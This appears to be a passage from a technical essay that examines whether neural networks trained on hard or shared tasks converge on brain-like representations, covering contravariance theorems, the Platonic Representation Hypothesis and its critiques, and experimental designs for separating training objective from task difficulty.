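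In the earlier example, one system's units carry x and y, the other's carry x + y and x − y, and the two systems match weakly. When y stays at 2 and x is −1, 0 and 1, the first system's x unit gives 0, 0, 1 after ReLU, with a bend in the middle. The second system's units give 1, 2, 3 and 0, 0, 0. Any weighted sum of these changes in equal steps, so it cannot produce 0, 0, 1. If the first system's next layer uses the bend, the second system cannot match it at that layer. The systems can match both before and after ReLU only if their bends fall in the same places, and then their units are the same up to scale.

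A ReLU unit counts as used if the task's inputs take z to both sides of zero and the next layer gives the unit a nonzero weight. Yamins and Nayebi's measure of difficulty, the number of used units that a layer needs for a loss of ε, is the required used-axis budget, m(ε). If the layer has d units in all, the theorem guarantees that

share of units with a partner ≥ m(ε) / d

Suppose a layer has 100 units, and a network needs at least 60 used units to reach a loss of 0.5 and at least 90 to reach 0.2. Two networks that meet the conditions then share at least 60% of their units at a loss of 0.5 and at least 90% at 0.2. If the layer had 1,000 units and the task still required only 60 or 90, the guarantees would fall to 6% and 9%. The guarantees therefore depend on how hard the task is for a network of that size.

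Real networks never match exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version of the theorem, which subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the mismatch. The penalty includes a constant that they have not calculated for any standard design, so the theorem does not yet give a percentage for a real pair of networks.

### How a match at the last layer spreads backwards

This result assumes a weak match at two adjacent layers. Yamins and Nayebi then derive such matches from a match at the last layer alone, in a process they call zippering. The name comes from a pattern in image-recognition networks trained from different random starting weights. Their layers nearly match linearly before each nonlinear step, match less well after it, and match more closely again at the next layer.

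The argument works backwards. Each network computes its last layer as a constant plus a weighted sum of nonlinear terms, one for each unit in the layer below. If the last layers match, then after a linear map has converted one into the other,

b + Σ vⱼ φ(gⱼ(x)) = b′ + Σ v′ᵢ φ(g′ᵢ(x))

where φ is the nonlinear function, g is the sum that reaches a unit, and v is the weight the next layer gives that unit. If no units duplicate or cancel one another, then with rare exceptions there is only one way to write a function as such a sum, much as there is only one way to write 2021 as a product of primes. The terms on the two sides must therefore be the same, which means that the units in the layer below match one to one. The same reasoning then applies to that layer and the one before it.

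With an inexact match, errors can grow on the way back. The approximate theorem guarantees that the share of units matched to accuracy θ is at least

1 − e² × (L² for each layer passed) / ((1 − θ)² d)

where e is the error at the last layer and L limits how much the error can grow from one layer to the one before. With invented values of e = 0.1, θ = 0.9, d = 100 and L = 2 throughout, the guarantee is 96% one layer back, 84% two layers back and 36% three layers back. Four layers back, it has disappeared. Yamins and Nayebi leave the calculation of realistic constants to future work.

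The theory extends to transformers, with one exception. It predicts unit-level matches inside the blocks that process each word and, in a suitable form, among the attention heads, which combine information from different words. It predicts only a weak match in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

### Which assumptions nobody has tested

The zippering theorems apply only to *minimal* networks, in which no unit is redundant. Nobody has shown that brains or large language models are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that m(ε)/d is often moderate or high in trained networks. One of their reasons is that larger language models keep reaching lower losses, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. But losses could fall even if most of the added units were redundant. They propose to measure the budget by pruning units or by retraining networks with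 narrower layers. For brains, they speculate that evolution favoured minimality because it saves energy.

The theorems also assume *generic* parameters, so they may not hold for certain exceptional weights. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being exceptions, but training doesn't draw weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training would favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open for both artificial and biological learning.

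The match at the last layer is easier to check, and two networks that do the same task almost perfectly may well have it. In most of Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, people and image-recognition networks showed low agreement in their errors, which is evidence against such a match, at least for altered pictures. A language model's last layer assigns a probability to every possible next word, and there is no reason to think that some final stage in a human brain does the same. The theorems therefore cannot show that a language model as a whole resembles a person. At most, they could apply to a part of the work that both do, if someone had identified matching outputs for it.

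Task difficulty is not itself a condition for zippering. Hard tasks matter because they make it more likely that a network of a given size needs all its units. A tiny network with no spare units, trained on an easy task, would be as tightly constrained as a large one trained on a hard task. The theory is therefore closer than its name suggests to the view that boundedness is what matters.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

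Contravariance concerns systems that share a task. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go further, claiming that networks with different objectives and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and texts are shadows cast by the same world. If they are right, a text predictor could come to represent things as people do even though its task differs from theirs.

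Huh and colleagues' main argument is *multitask scaling*. Fewer representations are good enough for ten tasks than for five of them, so models have fewer options as they do more tasks. Huh and colleagues identify this with the contravariance principle. They treat each training example as a further constraint, and next-word prediction as many tasks in one. They also argue that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that networks favour simple solutions, a preference that grows stronger with size.

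As the systems (4, 5) and (7, 2) showed, piling up tasks does not bring two systems together unless the tasks have something in common. For Huh and colleagues, the common element is the world behind the data. They prove convergence for an idealised case in which pictures and words both record every event without loss. The learners in this case have to tell pairs of things that occur close together from random pairs. Whether they learn from pictures or words, the similarity they assign to a and b becomes, up to a constant,

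ln [P(a | b) / P(a)]

If forks appear in 1% of scenes but in 50% of scenes with a knife, the pointwise mutual information between forks and knives is ln 50, or about 3.9. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and texts lose information. For example, a description does not fully convey a solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech.

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) emphasises the variety of tasks, arguing that representations can converge if the tasks together cover the space of the underlying data. It also argues that a shortage of energy or computation could make representations more alike by removing superfluous activity, whereas Huh and colleagues suggest that it could push specialised systems towards shortcuts that others do not share.

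The evidence in Huh and colleagues' experiments is mixed. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a standard set of vision tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. They also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions, by measuring what fraction of each item's nearest neighbours in one model were also its nearest neighbours in the other. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

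The distances between colours in language models trained on text resemble the distances that people perceive, and Huh and colleagues found a similar arrangement using how often colours occur together in images. The language models' training objective is quite unlike seeing, but it still produced a human-like representation, though of only one simple domain. Huh and colleagues also mention a less interesting cause of convergence: researchers often set out to build systems that reason and perform like people.

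Yamins and Nayebi regard the two ideas as related but distinct. They expect systems that solve the same hard task to match very closely, but they expect a much lower minimum similarity between systems whose tasks merely concern the same world.

### What remains after correcting the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later disputed how much of the convergence is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two ways in which larger models can appear more alike without being so. When models have many units and are tested on few inputs, common similarity measures give positive scores even to unrelated representations. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

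Their correction shuffles how items are paired between the two models, then repeats the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. Only the part of the score above the typical shuffled score counts as similarity. After this correction, the convergence on measures of overall structure largely disappeared. Models still agreed significantly on which items are near neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. The problem affects nearest-neighbour scores less. With ten neighbours and 1,001 items, unrelated representations share only 1% of neighbours on average, so a score of 0.16 in a test of that size would be well above chance.

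*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes from this work that the apparent convergence may partly reflect chance correlations, and it calls for a more task-based analysis. That is a fair criticism of the measures of overall structure, but chance correlations do not explain the agreement on neighbours, which remained after the correction.

There is still no settled interpretation of the difference between the measures. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they differ in what they compare, not only in whether they use near or distant items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a score also depends on the test data, so the models alone probably don't explain it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes four studies that applied different criteria to the same models and reached conflicting conclusions.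 The evidence therefore best supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which models with different training tend to represent a cat as closer to a dog than to a hammer, but not by the same amount.

### The same function with different representations

A more basic objection to convergence from difficulty is that a task constrains a network's outputs, but different internal representations can produce exactly the same outputs. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by c, and must output six times the input. The pairs (1, 6), (2, 3) and (0.1, 60) all give the correct output for every input, so making the task harder cannot eliminate any of them.

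Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the optimal solutions for two-layer linear networks. In these networks, the second layer can undo almost any reversible transformation of the first layer's output. To show how much freedom this leaves, they took a network that had to place items in a hierarchy of categories and chose weights that made the items' internal representations form the outline of an elephant. The network still did its task perfectly. They also showed that networks can have the same representations and compute different functions.

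They then took a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits, and altered its weights until its activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The label it gave each training image did not change.

This is a problem for two measures researchers use to compare networks with brains. One is how well one network's activity linearly predicts another's. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, this depended mainly on the type of solution each network used, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. The other is representational similarity analysis, whose scores fluctuated unpredictably in the simulations unless something other than the task constrained the representations.

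*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to networks with one layer of nonlinear units. It shows that a broad class of changes that preserve a network's function can be reduced to adding, duplicating and rescaling units. For example, a network's output might depend on one unit, with activity 1 for a cat, 1 for a dog and 0 for a hammer. Adding a second unit that the output ignores, with activity 0, 10 and 0, leaves the output unchanged but makes the cat's representation ten times as far from the dog's as from the hammer's.

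As a network of ReLU or similar units gains spare units, the range of its possible similarity scores with a fixed brain recording widens, up to limits that do not depend on what the network computes. With few test images, those limits can be near-perfect positive and negative correlations. Theiss and colleagues conclude that contravariance "need not hold" for networks with spare units unless something else constrains them. If developers make models larger as tasks get harder, the range of possible representations need not narrow.

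### Whether minimality answers the objection

Minimality answers part of this because it excludes unused and duplicate units. Yamins and Nayebi accept that such units can dominate a raw similarity score, and they describe ways to remove the units' contribution and compare the core that remains. The linear networks do not contradict their theorems, because a network without bends has no used units in their sense, so the guaranteed share is zero.

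But even a network with no spare units can solve a task in more than one way. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two ReLU units on a task called XOR, in which the output must be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. One unit is not enough for this. Training produced two families of solutions with nearly uncorrelated representations. For instance, a network can compute

max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

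or

max(0, x + y) − 2 max(0, x + y − 1)

Both networks are right on all four inputs. In the first, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) activate different units, while in the second they produce identical activity. The networks also compute different functions. When both inputs are 0.5, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so a task that included this input would rule out one of them. This is consistent with contravariance as Cao and Yamins intended it, but it also shows that minimality doesn't remove the need for a sufficiently demanding task.

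Minimality also leaves the scale of each ReLU unit undetermined. Rescaling a unit changes the distances between representations, but the next layer's weights can compensate, so the function is unchanged and the strong match remains. Fixing those distances requires a further pressure. Braun and colleagues tested several in linear networks and found that robustness to noise in the weights fixed the distances, but good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs did not. The earlier example suggests why, since an error of 0.1 in the first weight can double the output if the weights are 0.1 and 60, but changes it by 4% if both are about 2.45.

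Choosing the solution with the smallest weights also determines the representational similarities in linear networks, and Theiss and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear ones under certain conditions. Training may favour such solutions even when the objective doesn't explicitly require them. Braun and colleagues' digit network started from small weights, and its representations reflected the task before the researchers rearranged them to look like elephants. Braun and colleagues suggest that a shared need for robust weights might explain why brains and networks sometimes have similar representations. In that case, a constraint on the systems would explain much of the similarity that convergence theories attribute to the task.

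Such limits would have to be similar in both systems to produce the same solution. In the example where the output is six times the input, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when a and c are both about 2.45. If the network must keep its internal activity and its second weight small instead, and the only input is 2, the best values are about 1.7 for a and 3.5 for c. Braun and colleagues found that, in general, each kind of limit leads to a single pattern of similarities, but different kinds usually lead to different patterns. A brain under pressure to save energy and a network under pressure to keep its weights small could therefore both perform the same task without waste and still represent it differently.

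## How an experiment could separate objective from difficulty

Suppose a network that labels photographs matches human brain activity better than a network that fills in missing patches of satellite images. The training objective might explain this, because labelling is closer to what people do. Other possible explanations are that labelling is the harder task, that the networks saw different pictures, or that one learned its task better. According to Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, most earlier comparisons were confounded in this way, because they used ready-made networks that differed in objective, architecture and data at once.

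Training every network from scratch solves only part of the problem, because changing the objective usually also changes the task's difficulty and how well the network performs. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) tracked networks during training and found that their match with brain activity rose along with their task performance. The correlation was 0.98 for one vision model and between 0.73 and 0.95 for a family of language models. These correlations don't show that better performance produces the match, since any two quantities that grow during training will correlate, but they do show that comparing a half-trained network with a fully trained one is unfair.

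Ma and Peters argued in 2020 that both the choice of task and its complexity matter. Complexity matters because, as they reasoned much like Cao and Yamins, a network may solve a simplified task in a way humans would not. The choice of task matters because one human ability often serves several purposes, and a network trained for only one of them does not have to meet the demands of the others, however hard its own task is.

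### Two objectives at two difficulties

The standard remedy is a crossed design, which combines every objective with every difficulty. Suppose four groups of networks have the same architecture and are trained on the same photographs with different labels. Under the near objective, the network classifies the object in the photograph as one of 8 broad kinds in the easy version and one of 1,000 narrow kinds in the hard version. Under the far objective, it estimates the size of the image file, which people have no reason to do. The easy version has 8 size bands, and the hard version divides them into 1,000.

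*Setting up for failure* (Radmard, Bays and Lengyel, 2025) kept a visual memory task the same but trained some networks to reproduce people's answers, including their errors, and others to perform the task optimally.

The researcher then measures how well the distances between objects in each network correlate with the distances people perceive. The scores below are invented.

| | Easy | Hard | Average |
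|---|---|---|---|
| Near objective | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Far objective | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.525 | |

The objective has an average effect of 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, and difficulty has an average effect of 0.525 − 0.375 = 0.15. The interaction is how much the effect of one factor depends on the other. Difficulty adds 0.20 under the near objective and 0.10 under the far one, so the interaction is 0.10.

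A study with only two of the four cells could be badly misleading. Comparing near/hard with far/easy would show a difference of 0.25, and researchers might attribute all of it to the objective. Comparing near/easy with far/hard would show that the far objective gives the better match, by 0.05. Even with accurate measurements, neither comparison could separate the effect of the objective from that of difficulty.

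### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Predicted scores | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The objective decides | Both near cells high, both far cells low | No gap between near and far at the same difficulty |
| Difficulty decides | Both hard cells high, both easy cells low | No rise from easy to hard |
| Difficulty helps only when the task is shared | A rise from easy to hard under the near objective only | An equal rise under the far objective |
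| Human-likeness peaks at human performance | Highest where the network performs about as well as people | A continued rise well beyond human performance |
| Neither factor matters once memory, data and computation are matched | Four similar scores | Clear differences that survive the matching |

The invented scores do not fit any of these theories exactly. The interaction is consistent with difficulty helping more on shared tasks, but difficulty also adds 0.10 on a task that people do not do. Real results would probably also be mixed, so the effect sizes would be more informative than choosing one theory.

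An experiment with only two levels of difficulty cannot test whether human-likeness peaks at human performance. Suppose the human-likeness score were 0.40 when networks performed worse than people, 0.60 when they performed equally well and 0.40 when they performed better. An experiment that included only the outer two levels would find no effect. Even with such a peak, very capable networks could still be useful models of people, as Ma and Peters explain. Cognitive scientists have long used *ideal observers*, models that perform a task as well as the available information allows. In many domains, these describe people only after researchers add limits such as noisy perception or a small memory.

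The theory based on limits needs a further test, because four similar scores could also come from an insensitive measure. A researcher could repeat the whole design with a tighter limit, such as a quarter of the units or a tenth of the photographs. If the theory is right, all four scores should change together. Network size is worth controlling in any case. Raugel and colleagues kept the objective and the images the same, and the average correlation between predicted and measured brain responses rose from 0.096 in their smallest network to 0.107 in one with about fifty times as many parameters.

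### Making two tasks equally hard

The design assumes that "hard" means the same thing under both objectives. Within one objective, tasks with nested labels are easy to compare. A network that can place a file in one of 1,000 size bands can also place it in one of 8, so the finer task is harder in Cao and Yamins's sense. But their definition cannot rank naming objects against estimating file sizes, since neither ability includes the other, so a researcher needs another common measure to compare difficulty across the two objectives.

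One possible measure of difficulty is *constraint strength*, which Yamins and Nayebi define as the fewest nonlinear units a layer needs to reach a given loss. But a task that needs few units in one network design may need many in another. The minimum is also hard to find, because a solution with 50 units may exist even if training fails to find it, so experiments give only an upper bound. The researcher must also decide which loss on one task corresponds to which loss on another. Guessing among 8 equally common classes gives a cross-entropy loss of ln 8, or about 2.1, while guessing among 1,000 gives ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A loss of 1 is therefore a much larger improvement over guessing with 1,000 classes than with 8.

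*Training effort* is easier to measure, for example as the number of updates a network needs to reach 80% accuracy. Comparing tasks this way assumes that the architecture and training algorithm suit both equally well. Slow learning also does not necessarily mean that a task has few solutions. A network may take a long time to memorise arbitrary labels for 10,000 photographs, even though many settings of its weights may produce those labels.

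*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) shows how to raise difficulty while changing almost nothing else. Its networks received the same ten random numbers and gave a yes-or-no answer in every condition. Only the number of inputs they had to combine changed. The more inputs the task combined, the less direct a path the network's representation took during training. This held both at equal accuracy and after equal training, two comparisons that differ because a network with a harder task usually needs more training to reach the same accuracy. The experiment did not test whether the networks resembled people.

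Matching networks on accuracy also doesn't necessarily remove every effect of their earlier training. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), networks with different training histories reached similar accuracy on handwritten digits but still had different representations after as many as 50,000 further updates on a common task. The networks were small and the task was simple, so the effect may differ in large models.

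The third option is to match the tasks on *performance relative to people*, for example by adjusting both until people get 75% right. This is the natural choice for testing whether resemblance peaks at human performance, but it assumes that people can do the far task. They might learn to estimate file sizes with practice, but adjusting the task of recovering passwords from hashes would never produce a useful human score. Where people can do both tasks, their scores reflect practice as well as difficulty. Recognising faces, for example, seems easy partly because people have done it all their lives.

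Ma and Peters add that claims of superhuman performance often rest on a narrow test. A network may beat people on the kind of photographs it was trained on but do much worse on photographs with an unfamiliar level of noise. A researcher would therefore have to specify the stimuli on which the network performs as well as people. Each method of equating difficulty can fail in its own way, so a difference between objectives is much more convincing if it appears under two methods than under only one.

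### Untrained networks and repeated runs

Each cell needs an untrained network with the same architecture for comparison. In Raugel and colleagues' largest network, the average correlation was 0.03 before training and 0.09 after, so a third of the final score did not come from training. If an untrained network scored 0.30 in the invented experiment, training would have added 0.05 in the far/easy cell and 0.30 in the near/hard cell.

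*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compared small language models trained on stories with models trained on computer code. It explains that random-weight models test whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the way the model divides text into pieces, and the fitted step that predicts brain responses. They are not a test against pure chance. This control also cannot show which part of the training made the difference, so the experiment needs the comparison between cells for that.

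Each cell also needs several training runs with different random starting weights. Ma and Peters suggest using such runs as one way to model differences between people. The runs can also be used to estimate how much of a difference between cells is due to chance. Suppose the scores in each cell have a standard deviation of 0.04 across runs, and there are three runs per cell. The standard error is then 0.023 for the average effect of either factor, but 0.046 for the interaction. An objective effect of 0.10 would be more than four standard errors from zero, while an interaction of 0.10 would be only about two. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effects would take four times as many runs, or twelve per cell. The interaction needs to be measured precisely because it distinguishes the shared-task theory from the theory that difficulty alone decides.

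A researcher must also vary the participants and the stimuli to test whether the result applies to other people and other pictures, because adding runs does not test this.

Behavioural tests raise another problem, because a network trained on file sizes has no output for naming objects and must be adapted before it can take the same test as people. Ma and Peters point out that with enough retraining almost any network could do a laboratory task perfectly, and we would then learn nothing from the test about the original training. They recommend changing as little as possible, for instance by freezing the network and training only a linear readout, with about as much practice on the task as a person would get.

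### Person-to-person variation as the ceiling

A score of 0.60 could be excellent or poor, depending on how well two people match each other. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this person-to-person match as the standard. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. The NeuroAI version also requires that its internal representations differ from a brain's by no more than one brain differs from another.

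The researcher chooses a measure M and computes two sets of values,

{M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)} for every pair of people i and j

{M(X_m, Xᵢ)} for the model m and every person i

where X stands for the responses to the same stimuli. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets, and if the model is not systematically further from people than they are from one another. A different measure gives a different test, so a model could pass with a linear match and fail with a match between single units.

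The values also need correcting for noise, because a person's brain does not respond identically to the same picture twice. For common measures, the correction divides the raw correlation by the square root of the product of two numbers, the consistency of the recorded responses and the consistency of the fitted mapping between systems. If these are 0.50 and 0.72, the divisor is 0.6, so a raw correlation of 0.36 becomes 0.60. If the corrected match between two people were 0.75, a network at 0.60 would have reached 80% of that ceiling.

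Failing to find a difference is weak evidence when there are few subjects. Many monkey datasets contain two or three animals, and two animals make only one pair, so a model could pass because the test had almost no chance of detecting a difference. Also requiring that the model not be systematically more distant helps, but only a larger sample can make the estimate precise.

The ceiling also affects how to interpret the crossed design. If people matched one another at only 0.60, the near/hard networks would already match people as closely as the measure can detect, and the true benefit of difficulty under the near objective might be larger than 0.20. This could happen in practice, since Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the between-subject level on common tests of high-level vision in monkeys and people, and nearly as much in mouse visual cortex. In the monkey dorsomedial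 frontal cortex, however, the best models fall far short, which leaves more room to detect differences. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison that uses the pattern of matches across brain regions as well as the size of each score.

Feather and colleagues' behavioural requirement also matters for theories of difficulty. They note that researchers generally do not consider superhuman systems brain-like, because an observer could tell them from people by their abilities. If researchers count every ability beyond the human level as a difference, a system's overall behavioural resemblance to people must, by definition, fall once it passes that level. To find out whether its internal representations also become less human, researchers have to report scores for those representations separately.

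### The closest experiment so far

Mehta and Bonner (2026) come closest to the full design in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*. They trained three networks for each combination of six numbers of classes, from 2 to 64, and five sources of labels, for a total of 90. They also trained networks on the usual 1,000 categories. All the networks had the same architecture, except for the size of the output layer, and learned from the same set of about a million photographs.

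Four of the label sources were existing networks, including CLIP, which had learned from pictures paired with text. Mehta and Bonner found the direction in which CLIP's representations of the photographs vary most and split the photographs at the median along it, giving two classes. Splitting along the next direction gave four, and so on. The fifth source applied the same procedure to raw pixels. Within each source the classes are nested, so telling 64 classes apart is harder than telling 8 apart.

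Networks trained with as few as eight classes, using labels derived from existing networks, matched high-level visual areas in people and monkeys as well as or better than networks trained with 1,000 classes. These networks were clearly better at matching human similarity judgments. A network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes matched those judgments better than the 1,000-class network for 82% of 1,854 object concepts. Networks trained on pixel-derived labels matched high-level visual areas less well than an untrained network did. Accuracy did not explain these results, since it differed widely between label sources that produced similar matches.

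A smaller experiment within the study is a better test of difficulty. Mehta and Bonner merged the 1,000 categories into broader groups using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. The 1,000 categories nest within these groups, so the 1,000-class task is strictly harder. The match with human judgments rose as the number of groups increased from 2 to 57, and with 10 or more groups it exceeded that of the 1,000-class network. The networks' representations therefore became more human-like as difficulty increased, then less so. This counts against the claim that harder tasks always produce a closer match, though there was only one network per condition and Mehta and Bonner did not test the differences among the coarse versions.

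This result is weaker evidence against Yamins and Nayebi's theory, which concerns linear and unit-level matches rather than distances between representations. When Mehta and Bonner used linear models to predict human brain responses, networks trained with coarse labels came close to the 1,000-class level with 8 classes and matched it by 32. On that measure, the extra difficulty improved the match little and did not worsen it.

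The labels also complicate the claim that a simple objective is enough. Eight classes carry at most three bits of information per photograph, but the choice of classes draws on what CLIP learned from human language. Mehta and Bonner partly addressed this with eight handmade classes based on whether something is natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoors or outdoors. Networks trained on these classes matched the 1,000-class network on brain responses and beat it on human judgments. But Mehta and Bonner chose these distinctions because they are known to organise the human visual system, so the objective was close to a human one by design.

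The pixel-derived labels are a far objective, but they are probably easy at all six intended levels of difficulty. Each split depends on one weighted sum of the pixel values in a shrunken photograph, so even the 64-class version requires only six such sums and almost no nonlinear processing. The poor match could therefore come from either the far objective or the easy task. The experiment lacks the far/hard cell. Assigning the 1,000 categories to eight groups at random could supply it, because a network would still have to recognise the objects but would group them in a way no person would.

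## Experiments that change difficulty and keep the kind of objective

A simpler experiment than the full crossed design keeps one kind of objective and varies only the difficulty. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 networks to reduce the average squared difference between their outputs and the correct ones, then measured solution degeneracy, which is how much networks that perform a task equally well still differ. If the contravariance principle is right, solution degeneracy should shrink as tasks get harder.

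The networks were recurrent, which means that their activity at each time step feeds into the next:

h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b)

Here h_t is the activity of the units at time t, x_t is the input, W_h and W_x are weights, and b is a set of constants. Tanh maps each sum to a value between −1 and 1. The output is a weighted sum of the activity.

Each of the 68 conditions had 50 networks that differed only in the randomness of their training, such as their starting weights. Fifteen conditions varied the difficulty of the task. The others varied the size of the network, the way it learned, or penalties on its weights.

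### Four tasks and three ways to make them harder

In the flip-flop task, each input channel carries −1, 0 or +1, and the network has to output the most recent nonzero value. If a channel gives +1, 0, 0, −1, 0, the correct outputs are +1, +1, +1, −1, −1. In delayed discrimination, two pulses arrive 5 to 20 time steps apart, and the network has to indicate which was larger. In sine-wave generation, the network has to produce a wave at the frequency specified by a constant input. In path integration, the network receives a direction and a speed at each step and has to track its position, as a person does when crossing a dark room.

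Huang and colleagues compared networks at equal performance by stopping training shortly after the mean squared error reached a fixed threshold. The threshold was 0.001 for flip-flop, 0.01 for delayed discrimination and 0.05 for the other two tasks. Within each difficulty condition, the final losses had a standard deviation of about 3% to 16% of their mean, with no consistent trend as tasks got harder.

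They raised difficulty in three ways. First, they added channels. In the flip-flop task, for example, they went from 3 channels to 32, which increases the number of combinations the network must be able to hold from 8 to more than 4 billion. In path integration, they went from two dimensions to three. Second, they lengthened the delay in delayed discrimination, the only task that requires information from many steps back. Third, they added an output to that task, so the network had to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign.

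The extra channels and the extra output make a task harder in Cao and Yamins's strict sense, because a network that can handle 32 channels can handle any 3 of them, and one that outputs both size and sign also does the original task. But the extra channels are independent copies of the same small problem. Recognising 1,000 kinds of object is hard in a different way, so the results may not carry over to it.

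### How they measured the differences

To measure how much the networks' behaviour differed, Huang and colleagues doubled the length of the trials (in delayed discrimination, only the delay) and took the standard deviation of the 50 networks' losses. This shows how much performance on unfamiliar trials varies between networks, but not whether the networks make the same mistakes. Two networks with a loss of 0.2 count as identical even if they fail on different trials. A measure such as error consistency would detect that difference.

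For dynamics, they fitted a matrix A that predicts each network's next activity from its recent activity. They then compared the matrices of two networks after rotating or reflecting one to fit the other as closely as possible:

distance = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where C is the rotation or reflection and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For weights, they compared the recurrent matrices W_h directly, after renumbering the units of one network to match the other as well as possible.

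Distance in dynamics and distance in weights can give different results for the same pair of networks. Suppose a network tracks two quantities, and at each step one falls to 0.9 of its value and the other to 0.5. If each unit carries one quantity, the recurrent matrix has rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5). If each unit carries an equal mixture of both, the rows can be (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7). If we leave out tanh for simplicity, these matrices describe both the weights and the dynamics. Rotating by 45 degrees turns one matrix into the other, so the distance in dynamics is 0. Renumbering the units cannot make the matrices match, so the distance in weights remains 0.4.

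### More similar dynamics, less similar weights

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties on the weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Adding channels had the effects in the first row in all four tasks. In delayed discrimination, a longer delay and the added output also had these effects. The study's abstract reports "mixed effects" on behaviour because it considers harder tasks together with stronger feature learning, and the two had opposite effects.

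The results for dynamics and weights also held in two other tests. One trained gated recurrent units, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, to generate sine waves. The other trained networks to predict the next state of a chaotic system with 16, 24 or 32 variables. Of all the tasks, this is the most similar to next-word prediction, although the system, unlike text, follows a fixed equation.

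The result for dynamics may be partly an effect of the measure. Huang and colleagues estimated how much distance noise alone produces by splitting each network's activity in two and comparing the halves. These distances were on average about a tenth of those between networks, so the networks did differ. But the noise distances also shrank as tasks got harder. Their 95% confidence interval went from 0.011–0.013 to 0.006–0.009 for flip-flop, and from 0.023–0.037 to 0.010–0.018 for path integration. If the measure shrinks all distances on harder tasks, networks will seem to converge more than they do. Dividing the distance between networks by the noise distance at each level of difficulty would help show how much convergence remains.

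Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the diverging weights. One is that harder tasks leave good solutions farther apart, with settings that work badly in between. The other is that on a harder task, the activity produced by a network's random starting weights is not enough, so the network has to change its internal weights substantially, which is called feature learning. On an easy task, the network can rely on that activity and change its weights very little, which researchers call lazy learning. Huang and Rajan (2026), in an account of the study for general readers with the same title, compare lazy learning to a student plugging numbers into a memorised formula.

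In all four tasks, the weights moved farther from their starting values as the number of channels grew. Larger movements in unrelated directions leave networks farther apart. If two networks start a distance of 1 apart, and each moves a distance m at right angles to the other's movement and to the line between their starting points, they end up √(1 + 2m²) apart. That distance is 1.04 if m is 0.2 and 1.73 if m is 1.

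Huang and colleagues kept the task the same and varied a setting that controls how much feature learning occurs, to test whether feature learning could cause the divergence. More feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike, as harder tasks had. It also made their behaviour on longer trials more varied, and worse on average in three of the tasks. Huang and colleagues suspect these networks had fitted the training trials too closely. Networks with similar dynamics on familiar trials can therefore still behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

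The divergence in weights is not strong evidence that the networks compute differently. The measure depends on the scale of the weights, so doubling every weight in two networks doubles the distance between them. The distance can also increase when we reverse the sign of a unit's constant and of all its weights to and from the input, the output and other units, even though the network still computes the same output because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x).

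### Representations did not follow the same pattern

Huang and colleagues also compared representations, using a method that finds the main directions of activity in each network and measures how well they correlate with those of another. Harder tasks did not consistently make networks more alike on this measure. They expected this result because the method treats each moment separately, while a recurrent network computes through changes in its activity over time.

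That is a reasonable explanation, but it limits what the study can show about brains. The usual methods for comparing networks with brains, linear prediction and representational similarity analysis, are also normally applied to responses without regard to how one state leads to the next, so convergence in dynamics gives little reason to expect higher scores on these methods.

Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks reduced variation in dynamics and behaviour, increased it in weights, and had no consistent effect on representations. Their claim that these findings "empirically validate the Contravariance Principle" is too strong. The informal principle doesn't specify which of these four should become more alike, so the experiment could hardly have refuted it.

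### Why larger networks varied less

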